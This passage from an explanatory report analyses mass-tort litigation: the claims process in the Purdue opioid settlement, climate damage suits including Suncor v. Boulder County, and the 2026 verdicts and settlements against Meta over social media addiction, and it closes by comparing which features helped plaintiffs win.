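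Individual victims have more reason to complain. The plan sets aside about $865 million for them, 12% of the total. Most other companies pay individuals nothing, and only those that went bankrupt, including Endo, Mallinckrodt and Rite Aid, have set up funds for them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

Nearly 140,000 people filed claims against Purdue. Under the original plan, a victim without prescription records could sign a sworn statement and receive $3,500, while people with records and the worst harms could get up to $48,000. The replacement plan dropped the sworn-statement option. In 2025 the fund's administrator told claimants to produce evidence that Purdue had made their drugs, and about 63,000 responded in time. Reuters' *After waiting years for justice, many Purdue opioid victims are defeated* (2026) found that the judge had rejected more than 40% of all claims by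 April.

Prescription records often no longer exist, because doctors and pharmacies generally have to keep them for only a few years. Doctors' notes usually name the drug but not the manufacturer. Mary Anne Blanton's mother took oxycodone and slow-release morphine for decades and died in 2017. Purdue developed both products, but other companies sold generic versions, and Blanton can't prove whose pills her mother took. Families who sued over lead paint had much the same problem. The governments didn't have to prove whose pills each patient took, because they were suing over the epidemic as a whole.

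Supporters of the new rules can point to the standard of proof, which is lower than a jury trial would require and which Judge Sean Lane, who approved the plan in November 2025, called "an exceedingly low bar." The minimum payment rose from $3,500 to $8,000, and the Sacklers put another $100 million into the fund. Because the fund is limited, each rejected claim leaves more for people who do have records. Almost all of the 58,000 claimants who voted backed the plan. But ProPublica and the Inquirer spoke to nearly two dozen victims who hadn't known about the stricter evidence rules until reporters told them, and found no detailed discussion of the change in the transcripts of ten court hearings. Edward Neiger, whose firm signed up victims, told Reuters that victims' lawyers had to accept the records requirement or "blow up the settlement."

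Purdue estimates that people who qualify will receive about $8,000 or $16,000, depending on how long they had prescriptions. Neiger's firm and its partner can take up to 40% of the payments to the 30,000 people they represent, so some of their clients may keep only $4,800. The higher payment is only about $1,000 more than the $15,000 average that Purdue paid Hanly's clients in 2007.

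## Why have climate damage suits rarely reached a trial?

Oil companies have never faced the pressure over climate change that opioid companies faced when they settled, with thousands of suits moving toward trial. Since 2017 states, cities and counties have sued oil companies for the costs of floods, fires and rising seas, and none of these cases has reached a trial. In the closest case, which concerned investors rather than climate damage, a New York judge found in 2019 no proof that ExxonMobil had misled shareholders about what climate regulation could cost it, as Newsday recounts. Most of the delay in the damage suits comes from a dispute over whose law applies.

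### Suing polluters under federal law

In 2004 eight states, New York City and three land trusts sued five power companies that together emitted about 650 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or 2.5% of all human emissions. The plaintiffs asked a judge to cap those emissions and lower the cap every year. They relied on federal common law, rules that federal judges had developed for disputes such as one state's sewage flowing into another.

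Judge-made federal law, called federal common law, gives way when Congress legislates on the same subject. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the US Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that the Clean Air Act had displaced federal common law on carbon dioxide from power plants. The Environmental Protection Agency hadn't yet limited emissions from existing plants, but the justices thought it enough that Congress had authorized the agency to do so. They left open whether people could still sue under state law.

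Kivalina, an Alaskan village of about 400 people, sued ExxonMobil and about two dozen other energy companies in 2008, seeking money instead of a cap on emissions. The village stands on a barrier island that storms are eroding because protective sea ice now forms later in the year, and moving the village would cost an estimated $95 million to $400 million. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2012, reasoning that if the Clean Air Act displaces a type of claim, it displaces every remedy for it, including damages. The Act offers no compensation to a village in Kivalina's position.

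### Suing sellers under state law

Later plaintiffs relied on state law and focused on what companies had told the public. The city of Boulder, Colorado, and Boulder County sued ExxonMobil and the oil company Suncor in April 2018, claiming public nuisance, trespass and other wrongs. They say the companies kept selling fossil fuels while hiding the dangers, much as local governments in California said lead paint makers had done. They already had some evidence from internal documents, published by journalists in 2015, showing that Exxon's own scientists had warned of global warming decades earlier.

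The companies tried to move these suits to federal court, where they expected judges to treat them as pollution cases and dismiss them. Columbia Law School's *Supreme Court Agrees to Hear Fossil Fuel Companies’ Appeal* (2026) describes how the dispute over which court should hear Boulder's case lasted five years. A federal judge sent the suit back to state court in 2019. The companies appealed, and the dispute went to the Supreme Court, back to the appeals court and then to the Supreme Court again, which declined to hear it in April 2023. The same order ended the dispute in ten other cases.

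The appeals don't explain all of the delay, because nobody paused the state case during them. The trial judge still took until June 2024 to rule on the motion to dismiss. The judge let the main claims proceed but dismissed a consumer-protection claim, partly because the statements Boulder complained of were too old. By comparison, Mississippi's suit against the cigarette makers went from filing to settlement in about three years.

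State judges disagreed about the companies' main defense once they could consider it. The companies argue that federal law controls pollution that crosses state lines, so a state can't apply its own law to it, even though Congress has displaced the federal common law that used to apply. A federal appeals court accepted this argument in 2021 and dismissed New York City's suit against Chevron and other oil companies. A Baltimore judge followed that decision in 2024, according to Jones Day's *City of Baltimore v. BP, et al* (2024). In March 2026 Maryland's highest court agreed, ending the climate suits by Baltimore, Annapolis and Anne Arundel County. It was the first state supreme court to uphold the complete dismissal of such a suit, according to Jones Day's *Maryland Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal of State Climate Change Suits* (2026). Justice Brynja Booth wrote that "no amount of creative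 pleading" could hide an attempt to regulate global conduct, as quoted in Condon's *Maryland Supreme Court Dismisses Baltimore And Annapolis Climate Lawsuits* (2026).

Hawaii's highest court let Honolulu's suit proceed in October 2023, and Colorado's did the same for Boulder in May 2025, by five votes to two. The Colorado majority reasoned that federal common law that no longer exists can't override state law, so only the Clean Air Act could block the suit. Congress can override state law by saying so, by regulating a field so fully that it leaves states no room, or by passing a law that the state's rules would obstruct. The majority found that the Act did not override Boulder's claims in any of these ways, because Boulder sought compensation from companies that produce and sell fuel, not limits on emissions. The judges expressed no view on whether Boulder would win, according to the Climate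 Litigation Database's *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*. Justice Carlos Samour, dissenting, warned of "regulatory chaos," Raymond reported for Reuters.

The dissent is right that a large enough award would change how much oil a company sells. A large enough award would have changed cigarette sales too, yet nobody thought that a state suing over smokers' medical bills was setting federal cigarette policy. The companies also struggle to explain why Congress would have removed every remedy for an injury without saying so.

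### Suncor v. Boulder County

The Supreme Court had turned down the companies' five earlier requests to take up this argument, according to Drilled, but it agreed in February 2026. The question is whether federal law bars state-law claims over injuries allegedly caused by the effect of interstate and international greenhouse-gas emissions on the climate. The justices added the question of whether they had the power to hear the case yet. They normally review only final judgments from state courts, and Boulder's case hasn't had a trial.

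Eight justices heard the case on October 5, 2026. Samuel Alito, who owns stock in the oil company ConocoPhillips, had withdrawn a week earlier.

Kannon Shanmugam, representing the companies, argued that under the Constitution's structure only federal law can govern pollution that crosses state lines. He also argued that the Clean Air Act blocks the suit, because making companies pay for emissions amounts to regulating them. The federal government supported the companies, although in 2023, under the previous administration, it had urged the justices not to hear the earlier appeal. Its position is awkward because the EPA has withdrawn its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the basis for regulating vehicle emissions of those gases. The agency maintains that the Act still bars using state claims to regulate emissions from other states.

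Kevin Russell, representing Boulder, said the case was about deception by producers, not emissions. Legal Planet, a blog by environmental law professors, gives further arguments for Boulder. UCLA professor Alejandro Camacho notes there that the Act contains clauses preserving state law. Preemption of state law also requires much clearer evidence of what Congress intended than displacement of federal judge-made law does. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company, even though federal law governed nuclear safety.

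Several justices doubted the oil companies' argument that the suits are unconstitutional. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reports that Elena Kagan asked which text or precedent supported it. Chief Justice John Roberts said that people can often sue in their own state over conduct that causes harm in many states. Kagan compared the case to the tobacco suits of the 1990s, according to Sanders (2026), in *The Supreme Court justices weren't buying some of Big Oil's arguments*. The article's publisher, the Center for Climate Integrity, backs the plaintiffs, and the headline slightly overstates how well the argument went for them. But Brett Kavanaugh spoke of a "wall of precedents" limiting what states can do about interstate pollution, and Kagan suggested that Boulder's theory seemed to rest on excessive emissions. Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate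 Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter* describes justices who were reluctant to find the suits unconstitutional but doubted whether they could be sustained.

Timing may decide the case. Clarence Thomas raised the issue with both sides, and Shanmugam conceded that the companies' only injury so far was their continuing legal fees. The justices had not ruled by mid-November 2026, and Beveridge & Diamond's *Climate Change and State Authority* predicts a decision before July 2027.

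Counts of similar pending cases range from two dozen to a little over 30. Camacho outlines five possible rulings, and the table also includes a tie.

| Ruling | Boulder's suit | Similar suits |
|---|---|---|
| The Court can't hear the case yet | Continues in Colorado | Continue, with the main question open |
| Federal law bars all such state claims | Ends | Nearly all end |
| Colorado can't apply its law to emissions from elsewhere | Continues on deception within Colorado | Survive if plaintiffs can rebuild them around local deception |
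| Federal law doesn't bar the claims | Goes on to discovery | Lose their biggest obstacle |
| The Court decides only one issue, such as the Clean Air Act | Depends on the issue | Companies can still argue the other issues, such as foreign affairs |
| A 4–4 tie | Continues in Colorado | No national rule, so states go on disagreeing |

The third ruling would follow *Ouellette* (1987), in which Vermont residents sued a New York paper mill that was polluting Lake Champlain. The Supreme Court let them use New York's nuisance law but not Vermont's. This rule works when the pollution comes from one mill, but Boulder's damage comes from emissions in every state and country. Boulder would have to prove its case under many laws at once or drop most of the emissions from its claim.

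Even a clear win for Boulder wouldn't revive the Maryland suits, because Maryland's judges also held that the claims failed under state law, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Maryland Shuts Down Climate-Change Litigation* explains. The US Supreme Court can't review that ruling. Congress could also make a win irrelevant. In September 2026 Republicans introduced bills to shield fossil fuel companies from climate suits, much as the 2005 law shielded gun makers.

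Some cases are moving ahead. Judges in Hawaii, Oregon and Washington refused to wait for the Supreme Court, according to the Center for Climate Integrity's *Judges reject Big Oil’s attempts to pause climate accountability cases* (2026). Honolulu sued in 2020 and has a trial date of May 8, 2029, set out in the Hawaii First Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Stay Proceedings* (2026).

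### Working out one company's share

If a case reaches trial, the plaintiffs will have to connect a company's products to local damage. Researchers in attribution science estimate how much climate change contributed to a particular event, and they can combine that estimate with records of who produced the fuel.

Suppose a flood does $500 million of damage to a city. Climate models suggest that the chance of a flood that size in any year was 1% before industrial emissions and is 2% now. Half of today's risk therefore comes from climate change, so half of the damage, $250 million, is attributed to it. Richard Heede, who traced historical emissions to fuel producers, put ExxonMobil's share of industrial carbon dioxide and methane from 1751 to 2010 at about 3.2%. On that basis, ExxonMobil's share of the damage is 3.2% of $250 million, or $8 million.

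The result depends heavily on the first step. If climate change had raised the yearly chance only from 1% to 1.25%, it would account for a fifth of the risk, and the company's share would be $3.2 million. The choice of dates matters too, since a court might count only the fuel sold after the company knew about the danger. In 2025 the climate scientists Christopher Callahan and Justin Mankin used a more direct method, simulating the climate with and without each company's emissions. They estimated that Chevron's emissions had caused $791 billion to $3.6 trillion in losses from extreme heat worldwide between 1991 and 2020.

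Unlike lead paint plaintiffs, climate plaintiffs don't have to work out whose product did the damage, since carbon dioxide mixes in the atmosphere and every ton adds a little to the warming. But each company's contribution is small. Without ExxonMobil's 3.2%, the yearly chance of the example flood would be about 1.97% instead of 2%, so the flood would almost certainly have happened anyway. Every company on Heede's list could make the same argument, which defeats the usual test of causation. Judges can ask instead whether a company was a substantial factor, but they must then decide how small a share can be and still count. The same problem would arise if many AI developers each contributed a little to one diffuse harm.

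Courts also have to decide who else is responsible. A ton of carbon dioxide might be attributed to the company that pumped the oil, the one that refined it or the driver who burned it, and if each had to pay for the full ton, the payments would exceed the damage. Many of the largest producers are state-owned and hard to sue, and the plaintiffs burn fuel themselves. *Boulder v. Suncor and the Case for Judicial Climate Adaptation* lists this spread of responsibility among the reasons courts have been reluctant to act on climate, along with the view that the harm is too far in the future and too complex to remedy.

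A company might also have to pay more than its calculated share. California courts held Sherwin-Williams liable for the whole lead paint award, although by its own count it had supplied about 3% of the lead. A company that expected to owe $8 million for the flood could face a claim for the full $250 million.

Focusing on deception helps with some of this, because drivers and foreign governments didn't run the companies' publicity campaigns. But Boulder would also need to show how much less fuel people would have burned if the companies had told the truth. If they would have burned 10% less of ExxonMobil's fuel, the company's share of the cost of the example flood would fall from $8 million to $800,000. The deception theory is therefore more useful for getting past federal law than for winning large damages, unless the judge accepts a loose causal test, as the judge in the California paint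 case did.

### The German answer

German judges have accepted that a company can owe a share of climate costs. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in Huaraz, Peru, lives below a lake that melting glaciers have enlarged. In 2015 he sued the German power company RWE for about €17,000 toward flood defenses. That was 0.47% of the estimated cost, matching RWE's estimated share of industrial emissions.

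A court in Essen dismissed the suit in 2016, but the appeals court in Hamm agreed to hear evidence, and its judges traveled to Peru to inspect the lake. In May 2025 they held that German property law can require a large emitter to help pay for protection against climate damage, in proportion to its emissions, even if the threatened house is on another continent. They also held that RWE's government permits were no defense. They rejected the concern that everyone could then sue everyone else, because an ordinary person's emissions are too small to make that person liable.

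Lliuya still lost. The court's expert put the chance of a flood reaching his house in the next 30 years at about 1%, which the judges considered too low to require RWE to act. In Germany, where no dispute between state and federal law stood in the way, the ruling answers the objection about small shares, but plaintiffs must still prove a serious risk to their own property. A proportional claim may also be worth little. Lliuya litigated for almost ten years over €17,000, with an environmental foundation covering his costs. A city suing over all its flood damage can ask for far more, which is one reason governments bring most of the American suits.

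## Why did social media companies lose in 2026?

Like the climate plaintiffs, the people suing social media companies had to get past a federal law that could have ended their cases early. Judges let the cases proceed, and by the end of March 2026 two juries had ruled against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. That August, about 2,400 suits were pending in federal court and another 3,300 in a single California state proceeding, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Allows Thousands of Social Media Suits* (2026). Young people, parents, school districts and states accuse Meta, Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap of designing their apps to addict children, and say this has led to depression, anxiety and eating disorders.

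### Suing over the design

Section 230, a 1996 statute, protects online services from liability for content that other people supply. If a girl stops eating after watching videos about extreme dieting, she generally can't sue YouTube for carrying them, because that would treat YouTube as the publisher of somebody else's videos. So the plaintiffs sued over what the companies built themselves, such as feeds that never end, videos that start automatically, and constant notifications. They argue that these features keep children on an app for hours regardless of what the videos show.

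*Lemmon v. Snap* had opened this route in 2021. Three young men had died when their car crashed at more than 100 miles an hour, and the parents of two of them blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect Snap, because the company had made the filter and could have removed it without changing anything its users posted.

An endless feed is harder to separate from the posts in it. In 2023, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, California, let plaintiffs sue over weak age checks and poor parental controls. But she ruled that Section 230 barred them from arguing that the feed should have an end, because deciding how to display other people's posts is part of publishing. She did let them argue that the companies should have warned users about the risk of addiction. By contrast, Judge Carolyn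 Kuhl, who handles the California state cases in Los Angeles, let a jury consider endless scrolling and autoplay as possible causes of harm and repeatedly told jurors not to consider content, according to The American Bazaar's *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* (2026).

Meta thinks this distinction is artificial. According to the law firm Hollingsworth LLP, Meta argued in the Los Angeles case that the plaintiff's addiction came from messages, likes and photos that other people had supplied. Meta has a point, since people wouldn't scroll for hours without content to look at. The best reply is that content can be necessary for the harm without being what the plaintiff complains about. That reply works well for autoplay and late-night notifications, but it is weaker for recommendation algorithms, because their purpose is to choose which posts a user sees.

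The companies asked a federal appeals court to decide, before any federal trial, whether Section 230 protected them. On August 10, 2026, the court refused because the appeal had come too early. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* explains that the judges treated Section 230 as a possible defense to liability, not as immunity from being sued. A company that relies on it may therefore have to hand over its files and go through a trial before an appeals court considers whether the law protects it. Gun makers have much stronger protection, since their 2005 law required judges to dismiss pending suits immediately.

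### Two verdicts in two days

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023 for deceiving consumers and creating a public nuisance. According to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), the complaint deliberately avoided treating Meta as a publisher. It accused the company of calling its apps safe for children despite repeated warnings from employees, and of steering children's accounts toward predatory adults.

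On March 24, 2026, a jury in Santa Fe found Meta liable on the consumer-protection claims and imposed $375 million in penalties. According to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026), the jury applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to 37,500 users on each of two counts, one for misrepresenting the apps' safety and one for "unconscionable practices". The state had wanted the same penalty for all 207,800 teenagers it said used the apps each month, which would have come to more than $2 billion.

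The Los Angeles verdict came a day later. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old named in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and told jurors that as a child she was on social media "all day long". TikTok and Snap had settled with her before trial. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, both testified. Her lawyers showed jurors internal papers, including a Meta document arguing that the company had to attract children before their teens to win them as teenagers.

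*Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay) reported that the jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. They found both companies negligent and awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube, plus $3 million in punitive damages. Good Morning America reported that the vote was ten to two on every question. California requires nine of twelve votes in a civil case, so there would have been no verdict if two more jurors had dissented.

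Meta and Google asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused on June 9, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff "regardless of any of the content found on that platform." She could have overturned the verdict only if no reasonable jury could have reached it. A California judge deciding whether to order a new trial weighs the evidence herself, but can grant one for weak evidence only if she is convinced that the jury clearly should have decided differently. Kuhl wasn't convinced, though she might still have found the case closer than the jury did. Meta filed its notice of appeal on July 7, and Google said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

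### Meta settles with the states

Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second phase of the New Mexico case without a jury. On August 6 he ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay $567 million over five years for screening, treatment and education. Including the jury's penalty, the total was $942 million, in a state of about two million people.

Later that month, Meta went to trial in Oakland against California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. These four states were among 29 that had sued together in 2023, after newspaper reports that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenage girls. The states accused Meta of hiding the dangers of its design and of collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, testified that the company consistently put profit ahead of safety.

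On August 26, before Zuckerberg could testify, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to 47 states. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) lists the changes Meta promised to make for children and teenagers:

- a hard cap on daily use, with pauses built in;
- no push notifications during school hours on weekdays;
- stronger age checks and parental controls;
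- limits on "like" counts and similar ways of comparing oneself with others;
- controls on bullying and on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm.

The deal also ties Meta's reforms to similar action by TikTok and YouTube, the Associated Press reported. That protects Meta from losing young users to rivals with looser rules, but it could make the reforms depend partly on companies that didn't sign.

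Meta had told the court that penalties in the Oakland case could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that unlikely, if not impossible, but even 2% of it would have been $28 billion. Meta had also just failed to get an appeals court to rule on Section 230 before the trial. Settling for $17 billion, about a month of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion, was probably a good bargain.

New Mexico and Florida stayed out of the settlement, whose reported total had risen to $18 billion by October. New Mexico did far better in a separate privacy case. A jury found more than 43 million violations after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica harvested Facebook users' data, and on October 21 a judge set the penalty at $25 billion, according to *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (Schuettler, 2026). That is roughly $580 per violation. The case was not about addiction,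 but it shows why a company with billions of users fears laws that penalize each violation. Meta says it will appeal.

The second Los Angeles trial, over the claims of two individual plaintiffs, ended without a verdict after the companies settled. The plaintiffs were S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois, and K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, who say they started using YouTube as early as age three. Both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Meta settled with S.J. a few days before the trial and with K.D.B. on October 30, two days after jury selection began, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). Snap settled with both on November 2, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

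Two other teenagers chosen for earlier test trials had also settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district chosen had settled with all the companies. The K.G.M. verdict is therefore the only one from the California proceeding, so it is an unreliable guide to what the other cases are worth. At $6 million each, the 3,300 California cases would cost the companies almost $20 billion, but that assumes every plaintiff's evidence is as strong as Kaley's. The companies may have settled partly to avoid a larger verdict from a second jury.

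### Did the apps cause the harm?

Depression has many causes, and teenagers suffered from it long before Instagram. Meta told the Los Angeles jury about Kaley's difficult home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. It says publicly that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app."

Kaley's lawyers didn't have to prove that Instagram was the main cause. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) contains seven questions covering two theories. On negligence, jurors decided whether Meta had been careless in designing or operating Instagram, and whether that was "a substantial factor in causing harm" to her. On warnings, they decided whether:

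1. Meta knew, or should have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors;
2. Meta knew, or should have known, that users wouldn't realize this;
3. Meta had failed to warn them adequately;
4. a reasonable company would have given a warning;
5. the lack of a warning was a substantial factor in harming her.

California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as something a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It has to be more than remote or trivial, but it needn't be the only cause. The jurors didn't have to say which feature had done the damage or which of Kaley's problems it had caused. They also didn't have to say how much of her illness it explained, so the verdict doesn't show whether they thought Instagram caused most of her depression or only made it somewhat worse.

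Statistics about teenagers in general can't settle an individual case. Suppose 15 of every 100 light users of social media become depressed, compared with 20 of every 100 heavy users. Even if heavy use causes the whole difference, only five of those 20 depressed heavy users would have stayed well with lighter use. The chance that heavy use made the difference for any one of them is therefore 25%, while a civil plaintiff normally has to prove that it was more likely than not. Causation might also run the other way, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

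A plaintiff can get around this with evidence about her own life, such as when her symptoms began and whether they eased when she used the apps less. She can also argue that the apps worsened an illness she would have had anyway. But judges in California can tell jurors that conduct isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, and when they do, the 25% problem applies again. The test gives jurors a lot of discretion, which probably helps a sympathetic plaintiff who joined at nine more than it helps an adult.

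The companies' better scientific objection concerns individual features. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) quotes Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics, who says it is unclear which features do the most harm. She says the evidence for each feature is weaker when researchers test it alone, because the combination is what affects children. That explanation is scientifically reasonable, but it creates a legal problem. If Section 230 protects only some of the features, a plaintiff may have to show what the unprotected ones did by themselves, which is where the evidence is weakest.

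In New Mexico, Biedscheid had to consider the whole state's teenagers, and found that Meta's platforms were a "significant contributing cause" of their mental health crisis. He compared Meta to one of several factories polluting a neighborhood. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* that Meta itself had introduced this analogy when trying to limit the remedies. Biedscheid also relied on rulings about lead paint, and on the old rule that someone who injures an unusually fragile person must pay for the whole injury. Under that rule, Meta had to address the harm it caused New Mexico's teenagers even if they were already more vulnerable than most.

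The rule about fragile victims only determines how much a defendant pays once the plaintiff has shown that it caused some harm. It doesn't help prove that Instagram harmed a particular teenager, or how much of the state's crisis Meta caused. Biedscheid relied on expert testimony and Meta's internal documents for that. To address addictive design, his order limits minors to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined, or about three hours a day, and hides "like" counts by default. He left alone the features critics blame most, endless scrolling, autoplay and recommendations, reasoning that Meta's rivals use them too and that restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage.

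New Mexico didn't have to prove that Meta's apps had made any particular child ill to win $375 million in penalties. The jury had to decide whether Meta had misled users and treated them unconscionably. Attorneys general had the same advantage when they sued mortgage lenders. The $17 billion settlement came before the Oakland jury could decide whether the apps had caused harm.

### What appeals could still undo

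The main danger for plaintiffs is Section 230. Because it is a federal law, the US Supreme Court could decide for the whole country whether it covers claims about design. Opioid companies never had the chance to win such a ruling on the nuisance claims against them, because those claims rested on state law. If the justices adopted Meta's view that the harm comes from other people's posts, most of the individual suits would probably fail. One of the appeals judges who heard the companies' early appeal seemed doubtful, remarking that Congress could have explicitly granted such broad protection if it had wanted to.

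Meta also argues that the suits violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards. It left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to what users do online. The plaintiffs describe that kind of feed, so the answer could greatly affect their cases.

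Biedscheid's order is also vulnerable because New Mexico's higher courts could decide that public nuisance doesn't cover products, as Oklahoma's and Maryland's did for opioids. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the state's nuisance statute generally doesn't allow damages, which is why the judge described the $567 million as a fund to clean up the problem. Meta could argue that the fund is still damages.

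| Result | Amount | Could an appeal undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury, deception and unconscionable practices | $375 million | Yes, but the deception count is less exposed to Section 230 because it concerns Meta's own statements |
| Los Angeles jury, negligence and failure to warn | $6 million | Yes, on Section 230, free speech or causation |
| New Mexico judge, public nuisance | $567 million | Yes, on the same grounds and on the scope of nuisance law |
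| Settlement with the states | $17 billion at first, later up to $18 billion | Not by a later court win, unless the agreement provides for it |

If Meta wins every appeal in these youth cases, it will save about $945 million, less than 6% of what it has agreed to pay the states. The appeals matter much more to the thousands of people still suing, who will struggle to get large settlements if the companies win.

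## Which features separate the wins from the losses?

Meta agreed to pay the states before any appeals court had ruled on whether their claims were sound, and most of the large payments in other campaigns were also agreed before such a ruling. Comparing only court rulings would therefore leave out most of the money. The last column of the table uses all five meanings of winning: a judgment that survives appeal, money, documents, changed conduct and new law. "Yes" means that a feature was present and helped the plaintiffs. The ratings describe each campaign at its strongest, so those for cigarettes reflect the litigation after the states sued.

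| Campaign | Traceable | No intervening wrongdoer | Few defendants, able to pay | Internal documents | Blameless victim or surrogate plaintiff | Deception or rule-breaking | No immunity | What plaintiffs won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Money ($246 billion), documents, conduct, arguably new law; some judgments for smokers |
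| Handguns | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Little money ($73 million in the main settlement), some documents; the main new law protected gun makers |
| Subprime mortgages | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Money and changed conduct, mostly for attorneys general; a judgment in Massachusetts |
| Lead paint | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | A judgment and money ($305 million), in California only |
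| Opioids | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Money (about $59 billion), documents, conduct |
| Climate change | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No verdict and no large settlement |
| Social media | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Money (at least $17 billion), documents, promised changes; judgments still open to appeal |

Some of these ratings are debatable. Oil companies are few and rich, for example, but the ones in court account for only a small share of emissions, so climate change is rated "partly" on defendants.

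The total number of features predicts very little. If a "yes" counts as one point and a "partly" as half a point, opioids, social media, lead paint and climate change all score five and a half out of seven. Yet opioid companies agreed to pay about $59 billion and Meta at least $17 billion, while the paint makers paid $305 million and the climate plaintiffs are still waiting for a trial. The total does separate handguns from these cases, with a score of three and a half.

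### Was any feature necessary or sufficient?

This section counts a campaign as a win if it got a large payment. A feature is necessary if no campaign won without it, and sufficient if every campaign that had it won. No feature was sufficient. For forty years, cigarette makers were few, rich and deceptive, and smokers' injuries did not depend on anyone else committing a crime, yet the companies paid nothing.

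**Traceability** wasn't necessary either. Paint makers paid in California although nobody could say whose paint was in which house. Gun makers were easy to identify whenever police had the weapon, and they still won most of their cases. Traceability matters much more in an injured person's lawsuit than in a government's. Children poisoned by lead in Wisconsin have yet to keep a verdict, and Purdue's bankruptcy judge has rejected many claims from families who can't show whose pills a relative took.

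Blaming **intervening wrongdoers** worked for gun makers sued by cities but not for opioid companies sued by governments, although doctors and street dealers stood between the pills and many of the deaths. The difference probably lies in the law each industry had to follow. The Controlled Substances Act requires wholesalers to look out for suspicious orders, so a wholesaler that blames a crooked pharmacy is pointing to the kind of wrongdoing it had a duty to watch for. Gun makers had no comparable duty to watch their dealers, and the 2005 immunity law treats a deliberate shooting as the only cause of the injury in a product-defect case.

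**Concentrated defendants** made a campaign simpler but didn't determine its outcome. Engstrom and Rabin point out that one company usually made, distributed and marketed a cigarette, whereas a painkiller passed from a manufacturer to a wholesaler to a pharmacy, on a doctor's prescription. A court then has to decide whether the manufacturer's sale to the wholesaler was a proximate cause of a town's losses when the patient got the pills several steps later. That complicated the opioid suits, but companies at every level still paid. Plaintiffs also need defendants who can pay. Two opioid makers, Purdue and Insys, had filed for bankruptcy by 2021, while every major cigarette maker stayed solvent.

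**Internal documents** helped in nearly every campaign that won large payments, but the Rhode Island jury saw the paint makers' files and the state still lost on legal grounds. Climate plaintiffs have Exxon's early warnings about global warming but no verdict. Plaintiffs usually get documents only after a judge lets the case go ahead, so having them is partly a result of success. The $25 billion mortgage settlement depended less on what executives had known than on employees who signed foreclosure papers without reading them.

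**A blameless victim or a surrogate plaintiff** comes closest to being necessary for a win. Smokers and OxyContin patients lost almost every early case, but the same industries paid billions once states sued. This is better evidence than any comparison between products, because the plaintiff changed while the product, the companies and the injuries stayed the same. Engstrom and Rabin add that state suits let private lawyers, whom many people distrust, work behind elected officials. State suits against cigarette makers were never overwhelmingly popular, but the public liked them better than smokers' own suits.

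There are exceptions. Florida juries have sided with many individual smokers since the *Engle* decision, and Purdue paid $75 million to about 5,000 patients in 2007. The feature is also so broad that almost every campaign has it. Cities sued over guns, lead paint and climate change too, and mostly lost.

**Deception or rule-breaking** made the clearest difference among the gun cases. The Sandy Hook families alleged that Bushmaster's advertising had broken a state law, and insurers paid them $73 million. Mexico couldn't point to particular illegal sales that gun makers had assisted, and it lost unanimously. Yet the federal judge who found that cigarette makers had conspired to deceive the public could not award the government any money for past harm.

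Every campaign that produced a large payment included an accusation of deception or rule-breaking, but so did most that failed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby that wants to curb these suits, complains in *Municipality Litigation* (2025) that allegations of corporate conspiracy are now the norm. The accusation alone is therefore a weak predictor of success, and evidence that a company broke a specific rule, such as the duty to report suspicious drug orders, is a better one.

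**The absence of immunity** was close to necessary for plaintiffs to win, since a full immunity law stops most suits before anyone weighs the evidence. The Sandy Hook families used one of the few exceptions in the 2005 gun law. That law was only part of the gun makers' advantage, because the highest courts of New York and Illinois had already ruled for the industry. Partial protection helped defendants much less. Smokers' lawyers found claims that the cigarette labeling law didn't block, and the young people suing Meta found claims that judges have so far allowed despite Section 230.

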